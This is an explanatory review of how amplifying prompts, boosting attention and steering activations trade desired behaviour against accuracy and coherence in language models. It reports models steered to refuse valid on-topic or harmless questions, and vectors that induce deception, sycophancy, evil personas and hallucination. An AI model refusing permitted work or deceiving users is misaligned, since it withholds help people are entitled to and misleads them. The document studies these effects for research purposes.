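Increasing the context's influence does not always help the user. In one experiment, the model was given a list of a user's old tweets as context and had to paraphrase a new tweet in that user's style. The tweets in the printed example cover swine flu, shaving blades, missed buses and many other topics. He et al. compared each paraphrase with what the user had actually written, using Rouge-1, which measures how many words two texts share.

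| λ | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rouge-1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Ordinary prompting did slightly worse than ignoring the tweets, and amplification made the match worse still. The best result came from keeping about half of the tweets' effect. He et al. think that the long list contained much irrelevant material, which weakening the context helped suppress. The differences are small, but the scores fall steadily as λ rises from −0.5.

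Three later papers used Context Steering as a baseline for their own competing or modified methods. They compared it with ordinary prompting on similar tasks, such as writing a product review in a particular user's style. The table shows how many of their overlap scores were higher with Context Steering than with ordinary prompting that included the user's history. The results for the first four models come from *CoSteer* (2025), the next two from *SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

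| Work | Model | Scores above ordinary prompting |
|---|---|---|
| *CoSteer* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 of 9 |
| *CoSteer* | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 of 9 |
| *CoSteer* | Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 9 |
| *CoSteer* | Qwen3-0.6B | 3 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8 of 8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 3 of 8, with one tie |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 of 3 |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2B, trained on the task | 0 of 3 |

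*CoSteer* used different strengths. Its formula starts from the prediction without context, so its values of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 are λ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on the scale used here. The figures are the best of the three for each task, which should favour guidance. Even so, Qwen3-0.6B's Rouge-1 score for writing scientific abstracts fell from 42.5 to 31.4 (here on a scale of 0 to 100). Neither model size nor age explains the pattern, since small and large models appear among both the gains and the losses.

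Wu and colleagues tested λ = 1 and λ = 2 separately, and both models did worse at the higher strength. Without any history, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.314 on Rouge-1. Adding the history lowered the score to 0.298, and amplifying it lowered the score further, to 0.254 at λ = 1 and 0.237 at λ = 2. The same pattern appeared in the shorter tweet task. The Gemma model, which had been trained on examples of the task, did benefit from the history, rising from 0.260 to about 0.328. Amplification then reduced its score to 0.287 at λ = 1 and 0.249 at λ = 2, slightly below its score without any history.

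Zhao and colleagues found that a lower strength worked best for their variant, which amplifies a cleaned-up description of the user's style instead of the full history. On a topic-writing task, its scores peaked at about λ = 0.2 to 0.3 and gradually declined up to 0.8, the highest value they tried. They suggest that excessive strength disturbs the content. That fits the film answers, but the scores measure overlap with what the user wrote, so a lower score could reflect either a false statement or an unexpected choice of words.

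Word overlap is a particularly poor guide to truth in this task, because the model has to describe experiences it never had. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a reviewer complained that their headphones wouldn't stay in place. An ordinarily prompted model, given the user's history, the star rating and a short summary, complained that the headphones were tight on the head. The score penalises that invention because its words differ from the reviewer's, and would have rewarded a lucky guess. None of the three works repeats the film study or the OpenBookQA test, so they extend the evidence on personalisation to newer models without showing whether those models would also find jokes in a film about replicants.

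## Do other ways of amplifying a prompt cost accuracy?

Other ways of amplifying a prompt reduce accuracy on some tasks, sometimes even at low strength. Context Steering tested accuracy only on multiple-choice questions. Other researchers have measured it on trivia, arithmetic, code and translation while amplifying a whole prompt, a system prompt, or the attention a model gives to an instruction. Most scores rise and then fall as strength increases. Recall of facts is one exception, since many models were already worse at it at λ = 0.5.

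### Better at reading, often worse at recall

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues compared λ = 0 with λ = 0.5 on nine standard benchmarks, using 15 models from three early families: OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia, and Meta's LLaMA. The baseline pass contained only the last token of the prompt, so guidance amplified the effect of almost the entire prompt, including the question. Context Steering, by contrast, keeps the question in both passes.

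The table gives the percentage of correct answers at λ = 0 and then at λ = 0.5, for five of the benchmarks and four of the models.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-12B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | predict the last word of a passage | 51.2 → 62.5 | 70.4 → 80.6 | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| ARC-easy | choose the answer to a school science question | 51.1 → 56.5 | 64.1 → 72.6 | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
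| BoolQ | answer yes or no about a passage | 61.8 → 62.6 | 67.6 → 67.8 | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| TriviaQA | answer a trivia question without a source | 14.7 → 15.2 | 33.4 → 32.1 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande | decide which of two people or things a sentence means | 58.3 → 55.6 | 65.0 → 63.4 | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

All 15 models improved on LAMBADA. LLaMA-7B scored 81.3%, beating the previous record of 77.9% set by Google's far larger PaLM-540B. Amplification suits this task because the passage largely determines the answer, so the words the passage makes more likely are often correct.

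On TriviaQA, where a model has to write the answer from stored knowledge, seven of the 15 models got worse, including all four LLaMA models. The LLaMA losses ranged from 3.3 points for the smallest model to 1.5 for the largest. The GPT-2 models gained up to one point, but even the best of them answered only about 15% correctly. Sanchez and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name anywhere, so a change in phrasing probably doesn't explain the losses. They don't discuss these losses, and report a consistent improvement except on WinoGrande and the harder ARC questions.

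Recall alone can't explain the pattern, though. ARC-easy also tests stored knowledge, and all 15 models improved on it. BoolQ supplies a passage to answer from, yet all four LLaMA models did worse on it. Every model did worse on WinoGrande, which asks, for example, whether Jennifer or Felicia wanted company when Jennifer dragged Felicia along to a workshop. Sanchez and colleagues write that they don't know why.

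The answer format may explain part of the difference between ARC-easy and TriviaQA. ARC-easy, like OpenBookQA, offers a few fixed options, and subtracting the baseline can correct a model's bias towards options that are common phrases. On TriviaQA, the model writes its own answer, so it can give a wrong name that the question strongly suggests.

An example from Sanchez and colleagues shows how such a name could come up. They gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and listed, at each step, the tokens whose probability the prompt had raised most. After the model wrote "Notre", the top four were "Basil", "Mos", "Cathedral" and "Mosque". The model still wrote "Dame" next, presumably because that word was very likely with or without the prompt. If the correct word were less likely to begin with, one of the raised tokens could more easily replace it.

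Because guidance needs two passes, Sanchez and colleagues also asked whether the extra computation would be better used to run a model twice as large. They found no significant difference on five of the nine benchmarks. Guidance did better on LAMBADA and SciQ, a set of science questions, while the larger model did better on TriviaQA and WinoGrande.

### Well-formed answers, worse reasoning

Most of these benchmarks need only a word or two in response. To test longer answers, Sanchez and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and AQuA, to the open chat models WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B.

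At low strength, more answers ended in a form that a program could read, and accuracy rose. At high strength, the answers still had the right form, but the reasoning got worse and accuracy fell. An application that checks only the form of an answer would not detect this drop in accuracy.

Sanchez and colleagues also had people compare answers that GPT4All, a small open chatbot, gave with and without guidance. The system prompts asked for unusual styles, such as a sad response, and the baseline pass contained the chatbot's default system prompt. At λ = 2, voters thought the guided answer followed the system prompt better 75% of the time. They found it more relevant to the user's question 52% of the time, so relevance had not suffered. Relevance dropped at λ = 3 and above. The 611 votes were spread across six guidance strengths, so the exact point where relevance starts to drop is uncertain,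 and nobody judged whether the answers were true.

### Stronger system prompts

Dong and colleagues tested newer models at λ = 0, 1 and 2, again with a default system prompt in the baseline pass. One of their five benchmarks was IFEval, which consists of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 300 words.

All five models followed these instructions best at λ = 1. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.8% to 80.3% on the strict version of the score, then fell to 76.7% at λ = 2. The other four models gained between 1 and 2.5 points at λ = 1, and at λ = 2 they scored lower than with ordinary prompting. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points at λ = 1, but the gains in their table average 3.1, and more than half of that comes from Llama.

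Dong and colleagues tested the models' accuracy by having them solve maths problems while playing a student who was good or bad at maths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Strong student, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | Weak student, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 |
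| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 |

Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 91% to 11% when it played a weak student. Wrong answers fit that role, so the drop means that the model followed its system prompt more closely. Every model lost accuracy when playing a strong student, by between 7.5 and 18 points at λ = 2, even though wrong answers go against the prompt in that role.

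Comparing the two roles also suggests how much of the weak student's drop in accuracy comes from playing the role well. At λ = 1, Qwen-2.5-14B lost 59.5 points as the weak student and only 2.5 as the strong one. Raising λ to 2 lowered its score by another 20.5 points as the weak student, but also by another 14.5 as the strong one, so much of the weak student's further drop may be general damage. The score can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish a struggling student's mistakes from nonsense.

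Dong and colleagues call the loss a "steering tax" on general abilities, but they don't explain why the model gets worse at maths when it plays a student who should be good at it. The strong student may differ from the default assistant mainly in manner, since the assistant is already good at arithmetic. Amplifying the difference would then make the model sound more like a student without improving its arithmetic.

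Amplification also made models reject valid questions when the system prompt restricted them to one subject, for example by making the model a medical assistant that should refuse other questions. At λ = 2, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81% of off-topic questions, up from 18%, but accepted only 44% of on-topic questions, down from 99%. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of on-topic questions "remains stable or even increases", but their table shows it falling at each step for all five models.

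Later in the paper, they acknowledge the fall and largely prevent it by changing the baseline. The baseline pass now described an assistant that answers every question regardless of its role, instead of a default assistant. With this baseline, Llama-3.1-8B still accepted 96% of questions within its subject at λ = 3 and refused 63% of ordinary off-topic ones. However, it refused only 5% of off-topic questions designed to trick it, compared with 30% at λ = 2 with the default baseline. The other four models refused fewer of these trick questions than they did with ordinary prompting.

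Guidance could also overshoot a persona. Dong and colleagues had the models write as people of different ages and compared the reading level of the text with a target for each age. Guidance improved the average match, mostly because ordinary prompting had made young children sound too educated. But for one of the two descriptions of an 18-year-old, Qwen-2.5-32B with ordinary prompting already wrote at US school grade 12.2, close to the target of 12. Guidance at λ = 1 lowered this to 9.0. This is some evidence that guidance produces caricatures, since it keeps pushing in the same direction after the text has reached the right level.

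### Boosting attention to the instruction

Guidance changes a model's scores after the model computes them, while attention boosting intervenes earlier. As a language model processes a token, components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the model takes from it. Attention boosting raises the weights of chosen tokens, usually those of an instruction. It doesn't add a vector to the model's internal states, though some researchers class it as activation steering. It also has no baseline pass, so it doesn't measure the difference the instruction makes, and its strength settings don't correspond to values of λ.

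The attention weights in each head add up to one, so giving more attention to the instruction leaves less for the rest of the text, including the user's question. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced SpotLight, which sets a minimum share of attention for the instruction. If the instruction has 5% of the attention in a head and the minimum is 10%, SpotLight doubles the instruction's weights and then rescales all the weights to add up to one, which leaves the instruction with about 9.5%. PASTA, an older method, lowers the weights of all other text in selected heads.

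With a minimum of 10%, Venkateswaran and Contractor improved IFEval scores for all seven models they tested. They also tried boosting facts in HotpotQA, a benchmark where each question comes with ten paragraphs, only two of them relevant. Boosting the relevant facts raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score from 54% to 59%. So attention boosting can improve accuracy when the boosted text contains the answer, although here the researchers already knew which facts were relevant.

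With higher minimums, models instructed to refuse harmful requests refused more of them, but they also refused more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. An extreme setting produced incoherent text.

SpotLight can also make a model lose track of the question, as Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues found in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025). They instructed Llama-3-8B to sound sad and asked it, "How do you define art?" With a minimum of 20%, the answer was full of sighs but still described art as a reflection of human experience. With 40%, the model talked only about its own sadness. Another language model, told to rate relevance regardless of correctness, gave the first answer 2 out of 2 and the second 0.

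Guardieiro and colleagues explain this loss with a simplified model of reasoning, in which rules from the instruction compete with rules from the rest of the prompt. Adding a constant B to the instruction's attention scores multiplies the influence of its rules, relative to the others, by e^B. This makes the instruction harder to override, but if B is too large, details needed for the answer stop having any effect.

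Their own method, InstABoost, multiplies the instruction's attention weights by the same constant in every head instead of enforcing a minimum share. Its answers stayed mostly relevant even when the constant was 19. On question-answering tasks it scored 62.5%, the same as ordinary prompting with the instruction. SpotLight scored 58% and PASTA 56%, though these differences are within the margin of error.

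The loss of accuracy is clearer in arithmetic. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to solve GSM8K problems and return each solution in a fixed data format. They boosted only the formatting instruction, not the problem.

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 79.2% | 82.7% |
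| Ordinary prompting with a few worked examples | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| SpotLight, minimum share of 10% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| SpotLight, minimum share of 30% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| PASTA, other text's weights cut to a tenth | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| PASTA, other text's weights cut to a hundredth | 99.2% | 48.1% |

At the stronger settings, both methods produced the right format almost every time, but more than half of the answers were wrong. A program could read nearly all of the answers, so formatting errors can't explain this. The model apparently attended so much to the format that it solved the problems badly. Kang and Kim found no public code for SpotLight and wrote their own version, so the exact figures might differ with the original.

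Plain prompting with worked examples was more accurate than either boosting method and matched the format about as well as the strongest settings. A few good examples may therefore make amplification unnecessary for a common requirement such as a data format.

### Where the curve turns

The best guidance strength seems to depend on how well ordinary prompting already works. Sanchez and colleagues tested translation between French and English, scoring outputs by their overlap with a human translation. With no examples in the prompt, Bloom-3B scored 14.2. This rose to 15.8 at λ = 0.1 and fell back to 14.2 at λ = 0.25. With one example, it started at 29.8 and fell to 28.5 at λ = 0.1. The example had already shown the model what to do, which probably left little for guidance to improve.

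Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Qwen-2.5-7B five differently worded versions of the IFEval system prompts. With ordinary prompting, its scores ranged from 56.8% to 63.8%. At λ = 1, they ranged from 65% to 69%. The worst version gained almost 12 points and the best gained about one, so guidance was partly making up for poor wording.

For code, the peak can come very early. Sanchez and colleagues had a small model, CodeGen-350M, write short programs and ran each one against a set of tests. (They print identical results for the two larger CodeGen models, probably by mistake, so only the smallest is a safe guide.)

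| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 11.0% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | 22.0% | 20.1% | 18.9% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 17.6% |

As guidance strength increased, the chance of success in a single attempt rose slightly and then fell, but the chance of finding at least one working program in 100 attempts fell from the start. Guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so repeated attempts are more alike. With guidance, the model never solved some problems that it had occasionally solved with ordinary prompting. Amplification is therefore less useful for anyone who generates many answers and keeps the best.

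*Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for a method that amplifies chosen parts of a coding prompt. An amplification strength of 1.25, where 1 means ordinary generation, reliably improved results for every model and benchmark in the study.

Behaviour that goes against a model's training peaks at a higher λ. In tests by Dong and colleagues, all five models were still moving closer to an assigned persona's opinions at λ = 2, by which point most had already become worse at following formatting instructions. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between λ = 0.5 and 1, and going higher only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt.

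Most tasks that gain are ones where the amplified text determines what a good answer looks like, such as completing a passage, keeping to a format or expressing a persona's views. Tasks tend to lose when they also depend on something the amplified text doesn't supply, such as a stored fact, a correct calculation or the details of the user's question. BoolQ is an exception, because the LLaMA models answered less accurately even though its passages contain the information needed.

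## Does steering a model's internal activations have the same cost?

Activation steering can damage a model in much the same way as strong guidance. Answers become less accurate, and the text becomes less coherent until it breaks down. Researchers have measured both effects in several models. There is less evidence about fabrication, because most studies either don't check whether statements in longer answers are true or treat every wrong answer as a hallucination. The damage also depends on where in the model the steering is applied, so choosing a better location can avoid some of it.

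### Adding a vector to the model's internal state

A language model represents each token and the text before it as a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Each layer of the model uses this state to compute an update and adds it to the state, and the final state determines the logits. Activation steering changes the state partway through the layers.

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, used this method to make two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, more creative. They had the models write two stories about each of 50 sets of three words. One prompt asked for a straightforward story. The other asked for a novel story and ruled out the obvious plot, so a story about "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" could not be about filling up a car. The researchers recorded the models' hidden states during writing and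 averaged them over each story. They then subtracted the average for the straightforward stories from the average for the creative ones, which gave a vector that points from straightforward writing towards creative writing.

When the model later answers a question, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the state at one layer, for every token the model generates:

steered state = original state + α · vector

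A positive α pushes the model towards creative writing, and a negative α pushes it away. Suppose a state had only two entries, averaging (3, 1) for creative stories and (1, 2) for plain ones. The vector would be (2, −1). With α = 0.5, the state (1, 2) becomes (2, 1.5), halfway to the creative average. With α = 3, it becomes (7, −1), far beyond both averages. The second entry changes too, even if it has more to do with sentence length than with creativity.

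Activation steering usually adds the same vector regardless of the question and the answer so far, while the difference that guidance amplifies depends on both. The steered activations then pass through the remaining layers, so doubling α does not necessarily double the change in the logits. Steering needs only one forward pass per token, though, and no instruction in the prompt.

The strength α has no standard unit. Its effect depends on the length of the vector, the layer, and how many layers receive the addition. Glazer and colleagues used values between −2 and 2. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) went up to 128 on one family of models and 512 on another in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*. They also shrank each steered state back to its original length, so in their method a very large α replaces nearly all of the original state with the direction of the vector.

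To compare steering with guidance fairly, a study would therefore have to match them by how much they change behaviour, then compare the damage. None of the studies discussed here does this. Several compare steering with ordinary prompting instead.

### How fast the damage grows

Von Rütte and colleagues attribute the breakdown at high strength to unfamiliar internal states. The later layers learned to process the states that earlier layers normally produce. A large addition pushes the state far outside that range, and the model starts to write gibberish. This explanation is plausible, but they don't test it separately.

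They measured how the damage grew as they steered four models, each with about seven billion parameters, more strongly towards qualities such as humour and creativity. They measured damage as the rise in perplexity on 128 high-quality conversations. Perplexity rises as a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next in a text. The desired quality increased roughly in proportion to the steering strength until it was present in nearly every answer, but the logarithm of perplexity rose with the square of the strength. If some strength doubles perplexity, then twice that strength multiplies it by 16, and three times multiplies it by 512.

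These curves fit the observations well, but von Rütte and colleagues chose them for that fit and did not derive them. Perplexity on a fixed set of conversations is only an indirect measure of how coherently the steered model writes, and it does not measure fabrication.

Moderate steering could work well. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, von Rütte and colleagues could vary the share of humorous answers between 26% and 84% while keeping perplexity below 10. Their vector for appropriate behaviour was meant to make models help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, but it made them help more or refuse more regardless of the request. Like guidance, steering amplifies everything that differs between the two sets of examples, including differences nobody intended.

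Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive a similar pattern mathematically in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They predict that the desired behaviour at first grows in proportion to the steering strength, while the loss of accuracy on unrelated questions grows with the square of the strength. Light steering would then be worthwhile, because doubling a low strength doubles the benefit, while the loss of accuracy quadruples but remains small.

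The square comes from assuming that side effects are random. A steering vector unrelated to the question should raise some wrong answers' scores and lower others, relative to the correct answer's score. These shifts nearly cancel out, but softmax takes exponentials, so a rise adds more weight than an equal fall removes. If two wrong answers start with the same weight, and one score rises by 0.2 while the other falls by the same amount, their combined weight increases by about 2%. Doubling the shifts to 0.4 increases it by about 8%.

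Wolf and colleagues report the predicted decline in their experiments with knowledge questions and coding. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on accuracy, and real accuracy can fall faster than that limit. The limit also holds only with a certain probability, which is 80% when there are ten candidate tokens for the answer. Finally, the shifts may not be random. If the vector favours wrong answers, the shifts don't cancel, and accuracy falls in proportion to the steering strength from the start.

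### Behaviour peaks while coherence falls

Very strong steering usually produces less of the intended behaviour than moderate steering does. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. For most behaviours, the behaviour score rose at low strengths, peaked, and then fell. Scores for coherence and for relevance to the question dropped steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. The behaviour score probably fell after its peak because incoherent text can't express a personality.

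Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance. Answers from a model prompted to adopt the same behaviours scored about 88 and 80. The steered averages may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so they probably overstate how much careful steering reduces coherence and relevance.

How well steering worked also depended on the behaviour. The table compares the average behaviour scores for steering and for prompting the same model.

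| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to portray Marie Curie convincingly. That would fit the losses on trivia questions under guidance. But when they varied the steering strength, stock characters reached some of the highest peaks and personality traits peaked lower, which doesn't fit their conclusion well. They also steered only one layer, and other layers might suit public figures better.

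One of the 50 behaviours was hallucination, and steering raised its score more than 60 points above prompting. This shows that a vector can make a model fabricate when fabrication is the aim, but not that a vector for humour or extraversion has the same effect. The scores for other behaviours can't show whether it does, because the relevance score penalised digressions and hallucinations together.

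### Auto Steer and 171 exam questions

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy more directly. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into a steering edit. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states into a large number of features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Auto Steer generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them, and sets new values for those features.

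Sprejer and colleagues chose 14 steering goals, including humorous, concise, empathetic and misleading. For each goal, Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters answered 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it matched the goal.

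| Model and measure | No instruction | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama-8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama-8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama-70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama-70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama-70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

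With Auto Steer, the smaller model's accuracy was about 20 points lower than with prompting, and the larger model's was more than 13 points lower. Both models also became less coherent, the smaller one severely. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best balance. But prompting raised the larger model's behaviour score by only 0.02, so it may have preserved accuracy partly because it barely changed the answers.

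The averages combine goals that had very different effects on accuracy. When Auto Steer made the smaller model concise, accuracy was still 60.8%. It fell to 32.2% when the goal was to be humorous, and to 24.7% when the goal was to be educational and accessible, which is about what guessing among four options would give. The questions already called for formal, analytical answers, so steering towards those qualities had little left to change. Accuracy fell most with goals that required a very different kind of text.

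Some of the lost accuracy comes from incoherence, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model failed to mark its choice in the required way, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. But incoherence can't explain all of the loss, since the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3. Many fluent answers were wrong, and about a third of the least coherent ones were right. Nobody checked the reasoning for invented facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the steered models fabricated.

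Sprejer and colleagues also tested only Auto Steer's default strength. The curves from von Rütte and colleagues and from Wolf and colleagues suggest that a lower setting would lose much less accuracy and keep a good part of the effect. Most users would get the default, so the result is a fair warning about the tool, but it can't show how much accuracy steering loses at its best setting.

### From better answers to invented ones

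Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Breaking the Block* of how fabrication can appear as steering strength rises. They also used a sparse autoencoder, but amplified a single feature that was most active at the start of the user's turn. One test question asked for the profession of Elsie Marley, an innkeeper remembered in an English folk song.

At strengths from 25 to 75, Qwen2.5-7B's answers became more polite, detailed and engaging. At 100 and above, the model fabricated information and produced repetitive or nonsensical text. Llama-3.1-8B's answers improved only between 15 and 25 and soon became repetitive above that. For another prompt, a misspelled French request for a cover letter, Qwen's answers were still improving at 100, but at higher strengths they switched languages and drifted off topic.

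The safe range of steering strengths can vary between models and even between questions for the same model. The evidence is limited to selected answers from a set of ten test questions, and nobody counted the false statements at each strength.

Glazer and colleagues provide the numbers missing from this example. They added the creativity vector from the story-writing task while the models answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, the test of stored knowledge on which the LLaMA models did worse with guidance. They also measured how surprising the models' stories were at each strength, using the average distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences.

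| α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers | 54.2% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers | 50.0% | 49.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, surprise | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, surprise | 0.058 | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.083 |

At α = 2, Qwen's accuracy fell 11 points while surprise rose 5%, and Llama's accuracy fell 6 points while surprise rose 12%. Pushing the models away from creativity made their stories more predictable and their trivia answers more accurate.

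This pattern doesn't fit the random side effects that Wolf and colleagues assume. If the creativity vector were unrelated to correctness, adding it and subtracting it should both lower accuracy. Glazer and colleagues tested the connection by building a second vector that pointed from the states behind correct trivia answers to those behind incorrect ones. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.69 in Llama and 0.74 in Qwen, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A vector for positive and negative film reviews showed no such similarity to either.

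Glazer and colleagues take this as evidence that creativity and hallucination share a mechanism. They also disabled individual parts of the models that contributed most to creative writing, by replacing each part's output with its average. This improved accuracy in several cases. For example, Llama had identified the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* as Greedo, but it correctly named Jabba the Hutt after they disabled one attention head.

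Part of the similarity may have a simpler explanation. The correct and incorrect answers came from different questions, so the second vector may partly reflect how hard or obscure a question is. The disabling experiments don't have this problem, although of the ten top-ranked parts, Glazer and colleagues highlight only those whose removal helped clearly more than removing random parts did.

Glazer and colleagues define a hallucination as a fluent but incorrect answer, so their accuracy figures are also their measure of hallucination. This is reasonable for short trivia answers, since a wrong name presented as fact is a fabrication. But answers must exactly match an accepted answer, so correct answers in unexpected wording and admissions of ignorance are also marked wrong. A model steered towards creativity might well phrase things unusually. The researchers checked that answer length and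 fluency stayed stable when they disabled parts of the model, but they report no such check for steering. The result is good evidence that a style vector can reduce factual accuracy, but weaker evidence about how much of the loss is fabrication.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, make it easier to create steering vectors for a model's character. The user describes a trait in plain language, and an automated process writes system prompts that encourage or suppress it. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of prompts. The original traits included evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to hallucinate. Adding the hallucination vector makes the model invent information.

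Subtracting a persona vector while the model writes can suppress an unwanted trait, but the researchers who introduced the method found that this also lowered accuracy on MMLU. In a follow-up, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 recent facts, which made it more likely to hallucinate. Subtracting the hallucination vector removed the increase, but the model's accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 37%.

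Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found a different pattern when they used persona vectors on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered the models towards and away from six traits: the original three, plus humorous, passionate and a helpless "loser" persona. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer for the trait and for coherence. Coherence fell in both directions, but sooner and more sharply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Yet for every trait except hallucination, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than half a percent, even at strengths where the model's ordinary answers had become incoherent.

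The different MMLU results probably have more than one cause. The follow-up study steered every layer, while Izawa and colleagues steered only one. Hallucination was also the exception in Izawa and colleagues' results. The test format may partly explain the contrast with Auto Steer. Sprejer and colleagues made the models write out their reasoning first, so the text could become incoherent before the answer. A multiple-choice test that needs only a letter wouldn't detect that.

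Perplexity also often failed to track coherence, and scores on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, declined only modestly and later than coherence did. Someone relying on these measures could easily choose a steering strength that ruins ordinary answers. The coherence score is itself ambiguous because the judge had to consider clarity, confusion and hallucination together, so a low score could mean either garbled text or a clear answer full of made-up claims.

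### Steering only three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues argue that much of the damage is avoidable. The hidden state contains everything the model has computed so far, including style, facts, places and dates. A vector taken from the whole state will include some of this unrelated information, and steering amplifies it along with the trait. They therefore looked for the place where the model first produces the trait.

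They compared persona vectors from neighbouring layers and found that the direction changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed nearly constant. The same three attention heads in that layer contributed most to the persona vector for all the traits, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama. Switching off heads like these in Qwen sharply reduced the personas that a system prompt would otherwise produce, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable.

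Steering only the three heads usually gave a better trade-off than steering the whole state. Izawa and colleagues calculated the average trait score each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above out of 100. When they made Qwen humorous, steering the three heads reached 60.7, while the usual method, which adds the vector to the whole state at the end of a layer, reached 17.8. Across the six traits, each amplified and suppressed, steering the three heads did best in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

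This supports the view that unrelated material in the vector causes part of the damage. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak found that vectors they built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed, perhaps because averaging over many examples removes accidental differences. But unfamiliar states could still cause part of the damage, since changing three heads may also keep the state closer to its normal range.

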